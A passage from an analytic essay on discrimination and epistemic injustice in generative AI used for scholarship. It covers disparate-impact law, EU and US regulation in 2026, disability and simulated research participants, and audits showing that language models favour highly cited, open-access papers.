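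*Griggs* supports them up to a point. North Carolina's diplomas accurately recorded who had finished school, but that did not help Duke Power, because the diploma had no proven connection with the job. Had diplomas predicted good work, the company could have kept its rule. Accurate reflection is therefore a defence only when a model reflects something its user needs to know. The defence also fails if the model exaggerates the skew in its sources. An article from Brookings warns that large language models could be even better than earlier systems at replicating, or "baking in", patterns of discrimination.

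Even a model that accurately reproduces a field's citation shares may disadvantage some scholars. Suppose 5% of citations, and 5% of the model's suggestions, go to scholars outside the West. If authors cite whatever it suggests, the share stays at 5% on average. Without the model, new journals and better translations might have raised it to 8%. In that case, non-Western scholars receive 50 of every 1,000 new citations instead of 80. They have lost nothing compared with the present, but they are 30 citations worse off than they would have been without the model. The second comparison is probably fairer, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

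A model has a justification for reproducing existing citation shares when a student asks who is most cited. But if she asks what to read about irrigation in the Sahel, the citation shares of agronomy as a whole have little bearing on her question. A model that relied on them to answer it would be in much the same position as Duke Power, which required high school diplomas without showing that they were related to job performance.

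A model can concentrate citations without seeing who wrote anything, as in experiments that hide the authors' names. Such a model can't be treating anyone worse because of a name. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which an employer fires everyone under 5′10″ without considering their sex. This isn't discrimination against women on a motive theory, but it is on a causal theory, because women are shorter on average and so lose their jobs more often.

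Citation counts can work as height does in that example. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, 300 of them by authors outside the West, and the model recommends only the 100 most cited, of which 12 are by those authors. Their papers have a 4% chance of selection, against 12.6% for the rest:

$$\frac{12/300}{88/700} \approx 0.32$$

American employment guidelines have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign since 1978. A ratio of 0.32 would therefore need an explanation. One might be that citations help readers find work that others have found useful, but whether this justifies using citation counts depends on the alternatives. If ranking papers by how closely they match the question served readers equally well and gave a ratio of 0.7, staying with citation counts would be hard to defend. If 30 of the 100 most cited papers had come from outside the West, the ratio would have been 1. The model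 would still have ignored obscure authors everywhere, but that would be the Matthew effect rather than discrimination.

Of the three, a model that favours well-written English presents the strongest case for indirect discrimination. The criterion is neutral, but like a demand for flawless German, it falls hardest on people who grew up speaking other languages. Wanting clear writing is legitimate, and a low score is fair if a manuscript is so confusing that a reviewer can't tell which patients received the drug. But if a copy-editor corrects the articles and prepositions in an understandable paper without changing its claims, and the model's score rises from 6.1 to 6.8, the extra 0.7 has nothing to do with the research.

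*The Ethics of Generative AI* suggests that these tools might help non-native speakers separate the skill of communicating ideas from the skill of having good ones. A journal could do this by having a model correct the language of every submission before anyone scores it. As that becomes cheaper and more reliable, journals have less excuse for letting polish affect the score.

### Who could answer for it

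Some people object that a lack of intent no longer excuses a bias once somebody has measured it. If a company reads an audit that found bias in its model and releases the next version without addressing it, calling the bias unintended sounds evasive.

People can know that an action will have an effect without intending that effect. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, although legislators knew that over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court held that they had acted "in spite of" the effect on women and not "because of" it, so there was no discriminatory purpose. But knowledge can create a duty even when there is no intent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that Google could be liable for autocomplete suggestions that violated someone's rights if it failed to act once it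 knew about them. Hacker and colleagues think the ruling is relevant to developers of language models, which they note could be called "large autocomplete engines".

Eidelson's theory supports the same conclusion, because a developer who knows about a skew and gives the affected scholars' interests no weight disrespects them. A developer might also have a decent reason to leave a skew alone temporarily, for instance if the only available fix made the model invent references. The objection is right that developers are more to blame when they know more. But the overlooked scholar was no better off before the audit than after it, which is a reason not to make her complaint depend on what the developer knew.

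Under EU non-discrimination law, liability is strict, so a claimant doesn't have to prove fault. Liability falls mainly on the deployer, the organisation that uses the model. Hacker and colleagues defend this with the old principle that whoever benefits from a tool should bear its burdens, and compare the deployer to a company that is liable for its employees' misconduct.

They want the provider, the company that develops the model, to be liable as well. The provider often caused the problem, through biased training data or skewed human feedback, and only the provider can correct it at the source. With joint and several liability, the victim can sue either company for the whole amount, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. If a publisher screened manuscripts with a model it had bought and the system marked down Nigerian authors, an author wouldn't have to find out whether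 the training data or the publisher's instructions were to blame, which she could hardly do anyway.

Joint liability would help such an author a great deal, but it would do little for scholars missing from a chatbot's reading lists. It determines who pays once a court has found unlawful discrimination, and a claim about reading lists would seldom lead to that finding.

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues divide the duties differently. They argue that fairness emerges only when a model is used, and that nobody yet understands well enough how choices made in development lead to harm later. They would therefore have providers disclose whom they supply, and have deployers share information about users and test their systems in context. They prefer this to numerical targets for outputs, such as selection rates within 80% of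 each other. This approach avoids forcing quotas on questions that have factual answers, but a scholar who has lost out would get information and no remedy, and they acknowledge that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability. The proposals are compatible, though, because disclosure would give claimants some of the evidence that a lawsuit needs.

Young held that everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, and that those with more power over it have more to do. This responsibility doesn't depend on identifying a culprit or going to court. In literature search, AI companies, large publishers and universities would have much more to do than the student who typed the question. Young's is probably the most accurate account of who is responsible, but it is also the easiest for each of them to ignore.

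### The law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act might look like the natural remedy, but it does little about biased text from a general chatbot.

| EU measure | What it covers | A chatbot that recommends scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Equality directives | Employment, and some goods and services open to the public | Only if there is a "particular disadvantage" or harassment |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Bias in the training data of high-risk systems | Outside its scope |
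| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models | Within its scope, but with no explicit duty to reduce bias |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Risk assessment for the most capable general-purpose models | Within its scope if the model is large enough, but discrimination isn't mentioned |
| Product Liability Directive | Death, injury, damaged property and lost data | Discrimination alone doesn't count |
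| AI Liability Directive | Would have eased claims for harm from AI, including some violations of fundamental rights | Never became law |

High-risk uses include recruitment, university admissions and grading, but not literature search or peer review. Article 10 would therefore apply to a system built to rank applicants for a lectureship. Even where it applies, Hacker and colleagues doubt that cleaning the training data is enough, because nobody can predict a model's output from its data alone. They propose amending Article 53 to extend Article 10's duties to all general-purpose models and to add a duty to assess and reduce biased output.

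*Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU* (2025) also concludes that the Act's provisions on discrimination and its provisions on generative AI tend not to overlap. Discriminatory content that equality law didn't already forbid therefore remains lawful. In 2024 Hacker and colleagues hoped that the code of practice for general-purpose models might fill some of the gap. But according to Raman and colleagues, the code prioritizes serious incidents and malfunctions over the aggregate effects of biased output, and inadequate representation is purely an aggregate effect.

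Later changes have not helped. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for the AI Liability Directive in 2025. In November of that year it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, including Article 10, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. This would delay the rules for hiring systems but would not affect chatbots that the rules never covered.

The United States has moved further, but in the opposite direction from Hacker and colleagues' proposals. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give up disparate-impact enforcement as far as they could. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), a Courthouse News report, quotes the opinion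 as saying that the doctrine covers only practices reflecting "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The opinion brings intent back into a part of American law that had not required it.

Other agencies have taken the same course.

- The Transportation Department rescinded part of its own rules in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
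- The Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases, arguing that it has no authority to bring them without specific intent, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* describes.
- The employment commission has sent a proposal to withdraw its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The government argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to protect themselves. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* reports this as the main complaint against the guidelines. It is a serious worry for AI too, because a company afraid of being sued over skewed reading lists could impose quotas on them, whatever the user had asked. But under *Griggs* an employer could already defend an unequal result by showing that the practice served a real purpose,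 and a developer could do the same.

The opinion would also make claims much harder to prove, because a plaintiff would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that outside factors did not. A developer could always name the unequal literature as the outside factor, which comes close to making the mirror excuse a legal defence.

Judges don't have to follow the Justice Department's opinion, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a rejected job applicant can still sue. Students have less protection. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the Education Department will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group of students as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce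 the disparate-impact rules on race and national origin that came with federal funding. If a university now adopts an AI tool that unintentionally serves one ethnic group of students badly, those students no longer have a remedy under these rules.

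## Epistemic injustice, with disability as the test case

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that prejudice can wrong people specifically as knowers, meaning people who learn things, make sense of them and tell others. This wrong doesn't depend on the kind of loss that discrimination law is concerned with, such as losing a job or a place on a course. When a model neglects a body of research, Fricker's idea suggests that the victims may be the people who did the research or who told researchers about their lives. She described two forms of the wrong, testimonial and hermeneutical.

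Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives someone's word too little weight because of a prejudice about who they are. Suppose a sighted geographer and a blind one each submit a field study of how people find their way around a city. The referee accepts the sighted author's field notes but asks the blind author to have a sighted colleague confirm hers. If nothing in her study makes her notes less reliable, she has suffered testimonial injustice, even if the journal publishes the paper.

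Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it, and lacks them because people like them had little say in forming its shared concepts. For decades, psychologists mostly described misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people as a deficit in the autistic person. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, named the "double empathy problem", in which each side misreads the other. Before that, an autistic student whose supervisor kept misreading her had few ways to describe the problem except as a symptom of her autism.

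Disability is a useful test of these ideas because it is a protected ground in EU employment law, so the same case can give rise to complaints of both discrimination and epistemic injustice. It is also Tali Otmani's main example.

### Four forms in generative AI

Earlier work on algorithms and epistemic injustice mostly concerned systems that classify people, such as the COMPAS software that American courts use to predict reoffending. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) extended the idea to systems that produce text and images, and distinguished four forms of epistemic injustice.

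*Amplified testimonial injustice* occurs when a model picks up prejudices that discredit a group from its training corpus and repeats them to a very large audience. The paper's main example is a pair of 2023 tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. GPT-3.5 complied with 80 of 100 prompts based on false stories, and GPT-4 complied with all 100. One of the stories was that the bereaved families of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were paid actors. The tests are good evidence that the models would write discrediting text on request, but they don't show whether the models wrote it unprompted. A scholarly case would be a model that answers a neutral question by dismissing research by autistic authors as anecdotal because much of its corpus does.

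*Manipulative testimonial injustice* is deliberate. For example, users of the forum 4chan circulated instructions for getting Microsoft's Bing Image Creator to produce white supremacist images. Kay and colleagues also include dismissing real evidence as AI-generated, as a congressional candidate in Missouri did with the video of George Floyd's murder. Deliberate misuse falls outside generative discrimination in scholarship, but scholars could dismiss real evidence this way without much malice. A reviewer might dismiss a disabled author's account of her own life because it reads like ChatGPT, when she had dictated it with AI software.

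*Hermeneutical ignorance* occurs when a model erases or distorts an experience because it lacks the cultural understanding to represent it. The image generator Midjourney produced "selfies" of Native Americans, Japanese feudal warriors and others, all with the same broad grin. A blogger recognised the grin as a modern American habit and compared the pictures with historical photographs in which people don't smile that way. Developers who share the habit could easily miss the problem.

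*Access injustice* means that people get worse information because of who they are or which language they use. When Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 about airstrikes in two conflicts, it gave higher death tolls in Arabic than in Hebrew, and in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, than in Turkish. Two historians working in different languages could therefore start from different figures for the same event without knowing it.

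Access injustice is the furthest from Fricker's idea. She set aside the unfair distribution of information and education because she wanted to isolate a wrong done to people as knowers. An Arabic speaker and a Hebrew speaker who get different figures have both been poorly served, but nobody has doubted the word of either. This form is perhaps better understood as ordinary disadvantage in access to a service, which generative discrimination already covers. The examples show that each form can occur, but they are old, and current models may behave very differently.

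### The coloniality of knowledge

Tali Otmani bases her argument on a broader claim from the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres. "Coloniality", a term he developed from the work of the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, refers to patterns of power that began under colonial rule and outlasted it. When these patterns shape knowledge, dominant frameworks systematically subordinate other ways of producing it. European thought passes as universal, while the thought of colonised peoples counts as culture, belief or raw material. For example, scholars might read a French study of Paris as a theory of modern cities, but assume a Senegalese study of Dakar applies only to Dakar.

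More citations therefore wouldn't satisfy people who hold this view. If everyone cited the Dakar study only as a source of examples, the ranking would stay the same.

Tali Otmani argues that training corpora intensify this process on an unprecedented scale, through the models' probabilistic logic rather than explicit rules. Her evidence is an experiment by Roe (2024), in which the image generator DALL-E 3 left out or marginalised non-Western traditions when asked to depict anthropological concepts. She states that the result carries over to text, but this needs its own test, since a language model can explain at length a tradition that an image generator never draws unless asked.

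The word "intensify" also requires a comparison with what students read before. One could have a model write a hundred introductions to urban sociology, then note which authors supply the theories and which supply the examples, both there and in a set of textbooks. If the textbooks were just as lopsided, the models would be passing the ranking on rather than intensifying it, though that would still be bad. Tali Otmani offers no such comparison, so her claim remains a plausible hypothesis.

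### Standing and disadvantage

Epistemic injustice concerns whether people have the standing they deserve as knowers, while generative discrimination concerns whether a group ends up worse off. They usually occur together, but either can occur alone.

Suppose 15% of the researchers in a field are disabled, and a model gives them 15% of the places on its reading lists, but takes every theory from a non-disabled author and every memoir from a disabled one. An auditor who only counts names would miss the problem, which is that the model presents disabled researchers only as sources of personal experience. This is much easier to describe as an injustice to them as knowers than as a numerical disadvantage.

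Suppose an AI research tool returns its statistics as pictures of tables, with no text that a screen reader can read aloud. A blind economist loses an hour each time she uses it. Her disability puts her at a disadvantage, and if the company has no good reason for using pictures, she has a decent case that this is discrimination, even though nobody has doubted anything she said.

### Whether a model can wrong a speaker

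Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer misjudges a speaker's credibility out of prejudice. A language model predicts text, and unless it forms a view of the speaker, it may be no more able to wrong her than a badly indexed library catalogue is.

Kay and colleagues avoid this problem by attributing the wrong to the people who use the model. In their account, users give the model too much credibility (a "credibility excess") and believe it over the person or group its output discredits. Philosophers disagree about whether giving one party too much credibility wrongs another. Fricker thought it usually didn't, while José Medina has argued that credibility is comparative, so too much for one side can mean too little for the other.

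Medina's view fits some cases well. A student reads a chatbot's summary of research on cochlear implants, then refuses to believe a Deaf lecturer who says the summary misses why many Deaf people don't want them. But if the student would have dismissed a hearing lecturer just as quickly, his only mistake is trusting chatbots too much. Establishing testimonial injustice would require comparing how he treats the two lecturers, which applies the logic of a swapped-identity audit to readers instead of the model.

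Hermeneutical injustice doesn't require the model to be a hearer, because Fricker regarded it as structural, with no individual perpetrator. If a model's output presents every misunderstanding between an autistic student and her supervisor as a symptom of autism, it helps maintain a gap in people's understanding.

### Exclusion as quality control

Some exclusions are correct. In a method called facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of someone who doesn't speak, often an autistic person, while they type. The method seemed to show that people could read and write when no one had suspected it. In controlled tests in the early 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the typist different pictures, and the typed answers matched the helper's picture. A model that leaves the method off a list of recommended techniques wrongs nobody, because including it would help to pass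 off the helpers' words as those of disabled people.

Fricker counts low credibility as unjust only when prejudice produces it. In practice, it is hard to tell prejudice from justified doubt, because the right method depends on the question. A referee who rejects a study of 12 wheelchair users as too small is right if the study estimates how many passengers avoid the metro, but probably wrong if it describes how people plan a journey when any lift might be broken. Applying the same sample-size rule to both studies is a mistake about evidence, though not necessarily a prejudiced one, and it mostly disadvantages small populations.

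Dominant groups wrote most of the rules of evidence, and someone who accepts the coloniality claim could object on that ground. A rule's origin is a reason to check it, but some rules will pass. The picture test, for example, protects people who don't speak from having other people's words attributed to them, regardless of who invented it.

### The universal user

Tali Otmani explains the exclusion of disabled people with the idea of the "universal user", which comes from a 2004 article by Oudshoorn and colleagues on gender and design in information technology. Designers who try to build for everybody tend to imagine a particular person, who in her account is young, able-bodied, Western, fluent in a dominant language and well connected to the internet. They don't decide to exclude anyone else, but disabled students are less visible in the data and fit the existing categories less well.

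She sees this happening in three places. Online text under-represents experiences of disability, the categories systems use reflect minimal accessibility standards, and the interfaces are hard for some disabled people to use. Only the interface claim is easy to check, since anyone can try a chatbot with a screen reader.

She then describes a spiral in which under-representation feeds on itself. Its steps have very different support.

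| Step | Support that Tali Otmani gives |
|---|---|
| Disability research appears in poorly indexed journals, in non-dominant languages, or as case studies and participatory projects | Her description, without figures |
| The selection criteria for training corpora suit such work badly | Her description, without figures |
| Models leave disabled people out or stereotype them | A systematic review of published studies |
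| Text from these models enters later training corpora | General research on training with model-written text, none of it about disability |
| Teaching tools suit disabled students less well, and gaps in achievement widen | Argument only |

The opening steps could well be true, but someone would need to count the texts to confirm them. Much disability research is in English and in indexed journals, and medicine publishes an enormous amount about disabled people. Corpora probably contain plenty of text about disability but much less by disabled people, which would be a problem of their standing as knowers more than of the volume of text. The spiral also requires disability to be less represented in models' output than in their corpora, which Tali Otmani doesn't show.

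For the review, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) surveyed the literature to build a taxonomy of the harms that algorithms do to disabled people. According to Tali Otmani, they documented that AI output either omits disabled people or reduces them to stereotypes, and doesn't convey how varied their situations are or how complex their experience is. This is the best-supported step, but it concerns algorithmic harm in general and doesn't establish that models overlook disability *scholarship*.

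### Gains in accessibility

Tali Otmani also acknowledges that the same tools remove barriers. Text-to-speech and live translation give students with visual, hearing or reading difficulties better access to lectures. Speech recognition lets a student take a written exam orally. She also cites a study by Fang and colleagues (2024), in which groups that included students with neurodevelopmental conditions used prompts from an AI system to draw mind maps together. Measures of creative thinking improved, and more so for the students with those conditions.

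Some of this predates generative AI. Kurzweil 3000, one of her examples, is reading software that schools have used since the 1990s. Newer models can do things it couldn't. In 2023 Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added image descriptions by GPT-4. A blind researcher can now ask a model what a graph shows, and then ask about an outlier, without waiting for a colleague. If the description is accurate, this help reduces access injustice.

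Models can also help with hermeneutical gaps. Kay and colleagues suggest that dialogue systems could offer people alternative interpretations of their experience, and that this might matter most to people isolated from others like them. An autistic student who describes trouble with her supervisor to a model may learn the term "double empathy problem" within seconds, if the reply includes it.

Tali Otmani's reservations are mostly practical. Lecturers often haven't learned how to teach disabled students, and a tool that flags a struggling student is of little use if nobody knows how to respond. Automated grading is a more direct problem, because systems trained on work that meets the usual academic norms mark down work that departs from them for reasons related to a disability. A dyslexic student might therefore get useful help from AI in writing an essay, then lose marks when the university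 uses AI to grade it.

### Simulated research participants

Replacing human participants with a model is the clearest case of speaking for people. Researchers have replaced disabled participants before, for instance by studying blindfolded sighted people instead of blind people. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recall that history and predict that researchers will repeat it with language models.

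Their main reason is that online text seldom states its author's identity, and when the words "a blind person" do appear, the writer is often sighted. A model asked to answer as a blind person therefore draws heavily on what sighted people say about blindness.

They tested this with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities such as "Black woman", "Generation Z" and "person with impaired vision". For each identity, they collected answers from members and from outsiders imitating a member. They then asked four models from 2023 the same questions, collected 100 answers per identity from each, and used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the imitators'.

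When four models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers about what life is like for the group were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures per model). On two questions where identity is merely relevant, such as views on immigration, this was true in 27 of 48 comparisons. Answering as a visually impaired person, GPT-4 wrote that its views on immigration were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". A blind person might talk about wages or the asylum system, like anyone else.

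Marginalisation alone didn't explain the effect. "White person" did worst on the first question, at 23 of 24, perhaps because white people rarely mention being white and other people mention it about them. The models showed no such effect when judging whether a message was toxic.

Wang and colleagues also argue that models *flatten* groups, giving less varied answers than real members would. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a model for making likely text more likely. That explanation seems doubtful. Suppose 70% of a group would answer yes and 30% no. The usual training penalty, averaged over the group, is

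$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to "yes". At $q = 0.7$ the penalty is 0.61, and at $q = 0.95$ it rises to 0.93. The objective therefore favours the true mixture and punishes a model that exaggerates the majority. Post-training and low sampling temperatures are likelier causes, and all four models had been through post-training. This matters because Wang and colleagues expect newer models trained in the same way to have the same limits. If the cause lies elsewhere, developers may find flattening easier to reduce.

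Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but didn't remove the problem. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre also helped in part, bringing the answers closer to those of actual group members. This substitution can't help with blindness, because a name doesn't show whether someone is blind.

Later audits found related distortions. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by three models with answers from people, and found that the models overemphasized racial markers and culturally coded language. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested whether the many characters a model plays remain distinct, and included disability status and medical history among their attributes.

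Another approach gives the model much more information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then asked a model to answer the General Social Survey as each of them. Tali Otmani's 85% figure comes from this study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate at reproducing people's answers as the people themselves were when they retook the survey two weeks later. People change some of their answers in that time, so the figure isn't the share of answers the simulations got right.

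Park and colleagues have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table shows each result divided by the participants' own consistency.

| What the prediction used | Answers that matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
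| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The top row matters most for minorities. It gives everyone the most common answer, which eliminates every minority opinion and still scores 75%. Adding demographic details, which researchers usually supply, raises the score by about one percentage point. A method can therefore score highly while silencing the people a survey ought to find.

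Together with the survey answers, the interviews closed 57% of the gap in how varied the responses were, but they did not make the simulations better at predicting choices in economic games. They also weaken Tali Otmani's objection that such results assume well-documented populations, because the interview documents the person directly. Park and colleagues set quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party, but not for disability. A two-hour spoken interview in English presumably suits few Deaf people who sign, so it is a fair example of a tool built for the universal user.

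*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) identifies rare and idiosyncratic answers as a weak point of simulated respondents, and warns that using them carelessly could misrepresent minorities. But simulations can predict differences between groups well. The simulator in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of such differences right 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Two recent Claude models scored 82.9% and 80.9% after seeing a few examples. These results count against the idea that models can only produce stereotypes or averages, though an overall score could still hide failures for small groups.

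A team led by Kim Seung-sup at Seoul National University found the most extreme result on disability. The fullest account is *대규모 LLM이 불평등 증폭?* by 안 (2026), a critic who worked from the team's slides and code and uses the same data himself. The team had Llama 3.3 answer a survey as each of 10,000 fictional Koreans, taken from a set that Nvidia had built to match official statistics. None was registered as disabled, compared with 5.9% of real adults, though five described themselves as disabled. None was gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, and none was born abroad.

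안 accepts these numbers but points out that the team had set the temperature to zero, so the model always gave its most likely answer. Even if the model had given each person the correct 5.9% probability of being disabled, it would have produced no disabled people at this setting, while random sampling would have produced about 590. This would be a technical bias that is easy to fix.

He doesn't claim that this happened. The fictional people came with descriptions of their families, hobbies and ambitions, which may have steered the model towards "no". The team's slides don't report what happens without those descriptions, or when "impossible to tell" is an option. The data set could also be at fault. An audit of it is titled *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026), which means that a simulated population can have the right number of old people and the right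 number of farmers but the wrong number of old farmers. 안 also objects to the claim, on a poster for the team's lecture, that language models amplify inequality. The experiment measured survey answers, and nobody had lost a service or a benefit because of them.

He is right about the poster, but a ministry that used such a survey to plan bus ramps would still not have consulted any registered disabled people. Raising the model's temperature might bring back the missing 590, but their opinions would still be the model's guesses. For people with impaired vision, the 2023 models' guesses resembled a sighted person's impression of blindness.

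Wang and colleagues think simulation can be reasonable for piloting a questionnaire, or where the material would distress real participants. Fricker's work suggests why its use shouldn't extend much further, even if accuracy improves. She distinguished an *informant*, who tells others what she knows, from a mere *source of information*, from which others extract it. A perfect simulation of a blind passenger would be an excellent source of information about bus ramps, but the passenger herself could say that the ramps are fine and the problem is unannounced stops, which nobody had thought to ask about.

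## Which papers and scholars a model selects

Any short reading list, whether it comes from a chatbot or a professor, leaves out good work. A student who asks a chatbot for ten papers may miss several hundred others worth reading. A model's omissions become discrimination only if they repeatedly exclude the same people without good reason. To test this, researchers compare a model's selections with those someone else would have made from the same literature.

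### How a skew builds up

A model learns only from text that its developer could obtain. If a paper is free to read online, the training corpus may contain all of it, sometimes in several copies. If it is behind a paywall, the corpus may contain only the title and abstract. If it exists only in print, or in a journal that no index covers, the corpus may not contain it at all.

The corpus also contains what other people wrote about the paper. An article cited 2,000 times has its title and authors in about 2,000 reference lists, while one cited five times has them in five. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) therefore uses citation counts to estimate how often a paper's details recur in the corpus. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that models recall papers mentioned often in their corpora and make up references where mentions are rare.

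Fabrication rates fit this explanation. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and checked the 69,557 results against three databases. In structural engineering, which publishes mostly in subscription journals, 50.1% of the references did not match a real paper. In language processing and AI, where far more of the literature is online, the figure was 26.6%. More than half of the failures closely resembled real papers, so both figures overstate how many references the models invented entirely. All ten models also did worse when asked for recent papers instead of foundational ones.

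Naser also cites an audit by Mugaanyi and colleagues, in which models fabricated more than 80% of references when the prompt concerned lower-income countries. Scholars who study these countries are therefore more likely to see a fabricated paper cited where their own could have been.

Models also recall some scholars better than others. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested whether models could list a scholar's co-authors, and the models did far better for highly cited scholars than for little-cited ones. Some replies only referred the user to Google Scholar, and one gave five hypothetical names with a warning to check them.

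Even when a tool searches an index first, the model ranks the results. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) describes such tools as recommenders, because they score the candidates, highlight one or more and give reasons. Researchers used to do much of this evaluation themselves.

Finally, an answer can include only a few references. If the limit is ten, the paper the model ranks eleventh gets no more attention than the one it ranks last.

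Modest differences at each step can compound. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 relevant papers on a topic come from outside the West, and the corpus includes 80% of the Western papers and 60% of the others. Of the papers in the corpus, the model can recall 50% of the Western ones but only 35% of the others. That leaves 280 Western papers and 63 others, so the non-Western share falls from 30% to 18% before the model ranks any papers.

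### Popular papers and open ones

Depending on the model, 77.3% to 91.8% of the references that Naser could verify were open access, compared with about 50% to 55% of published literature. The models' median citation counts for verified references ranged from 359 to 1,132, while the medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the skew. The prompts asked for references that were "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational", and someone who asks for seminal papers wants highly cited ones. The open-access baseline also ignores differences between fields. Suppose 95% of AI papers are free to read, against 52% in the other three fields. Since the models gave more real references in AI, a fair baseline would be about 65%. Every model would still exceed it, but by 12 to 27 points rather than up to 40.

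The models that fabricated least generally skewed most toward open-access and highly cited papers. GPT-5 mini had the lowest failure rate, 11.4%, but 91.8% of its real references were open access and their median citation count was 1,036. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest failure rate, 56.8%, the open-access share was 77.3% and the median citation count was 362. This makes sense if a model is most accurate about papers that appeared many times in its training data, because those are mostly famous.

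Naser's advice to catch fabrications by comparing several models' output has a similar drawback. Of the titles that at least three models generated for the same prompt, 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of titles that only one model generated. Keeping only the shared titles would remove most fabrications, but also real papers too obscure to appear in several models' output.

A fairer comparison is with the references that authors chose themselves. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers from leading journals. For each paper, they asked for as many references as it had. Their software matched about 43% of the suggestions to real papers, which is probably an undercount. About 90% of the matched papers were in the most cited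 10% for their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the original papers' own references.

Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4o's real suggestions had more citations than an equal number of the authors' *most cited* references. If GPT-4o gave 12 real suggestions for a paper with 30 references, they were compared with the authors' top 12. A comparison with all 30 would be open to the objection that a model remembers mostly famous papers, so its real suggestions are bound to look more prominent. The comparison with the top 12 is the most convincing evidence of a popularity skew because it favours the human authors as much as possible.

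The suggested references were about as close to each paper's subject as the paper's own references were. The suggestions also tended to have shorter titles and fewer authors, perhaps because such references are easier to reproduce exactly.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and had six models write replacements that cited real papers. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the original authors chose, except in sentences that criticised or contrasted the cited work. In those sentences the gap was much smaller, and two models chose less-cited papers than the original authors had.

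The age gap between the work cited by the models and by human authors was largest in critical sentences, where the models chose work 1.6 to 3.3 years older. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because the conference papers appeared after the models' training had ended and often cited very new work. But the gap remained among older works that the models could have known. Human authors use critical citations to argue with recent and less famous papers, so newcomers may lose the attention that comes from disagreement if models choose the citations. Critical sentences also made up a smaller share of the total for the models, 10.7% to 17.2%, compared with 19% for the human authors.

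Authors who lack connections may benefit when a model selects references, because it has no personal ties to favour. Liu and colleagues found that 7% to 10% of human-selected citations were to the citing authors' own work or that of a direct co-author, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% of model-selected citations. Algaba and colleagues also found fewer self-citations among the models' selections. However, Liu and colleagues could trace such connections for only about a quarter of the human citations, and their network covers early-career and non-Western researchers poorly.

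These audits mostly test the model's memory, and a tool with a search engine might behave differently. Algaba and colleagues expected search-based tools mainly to repeat the patterns of earlier academic search engines. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, its citations remained less critical than the human authors'. That check measured the tone of the sentences, so it doesn't show whether search reduces the popularity skew.

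### A test without names or citation counts

A model might keep choosing the same papers even if it could not tell which ones were famous. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a method for training a small model to imitate a larger one. All had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both classics and obscure papers. The researchers kept each paper's title and abstract but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts.

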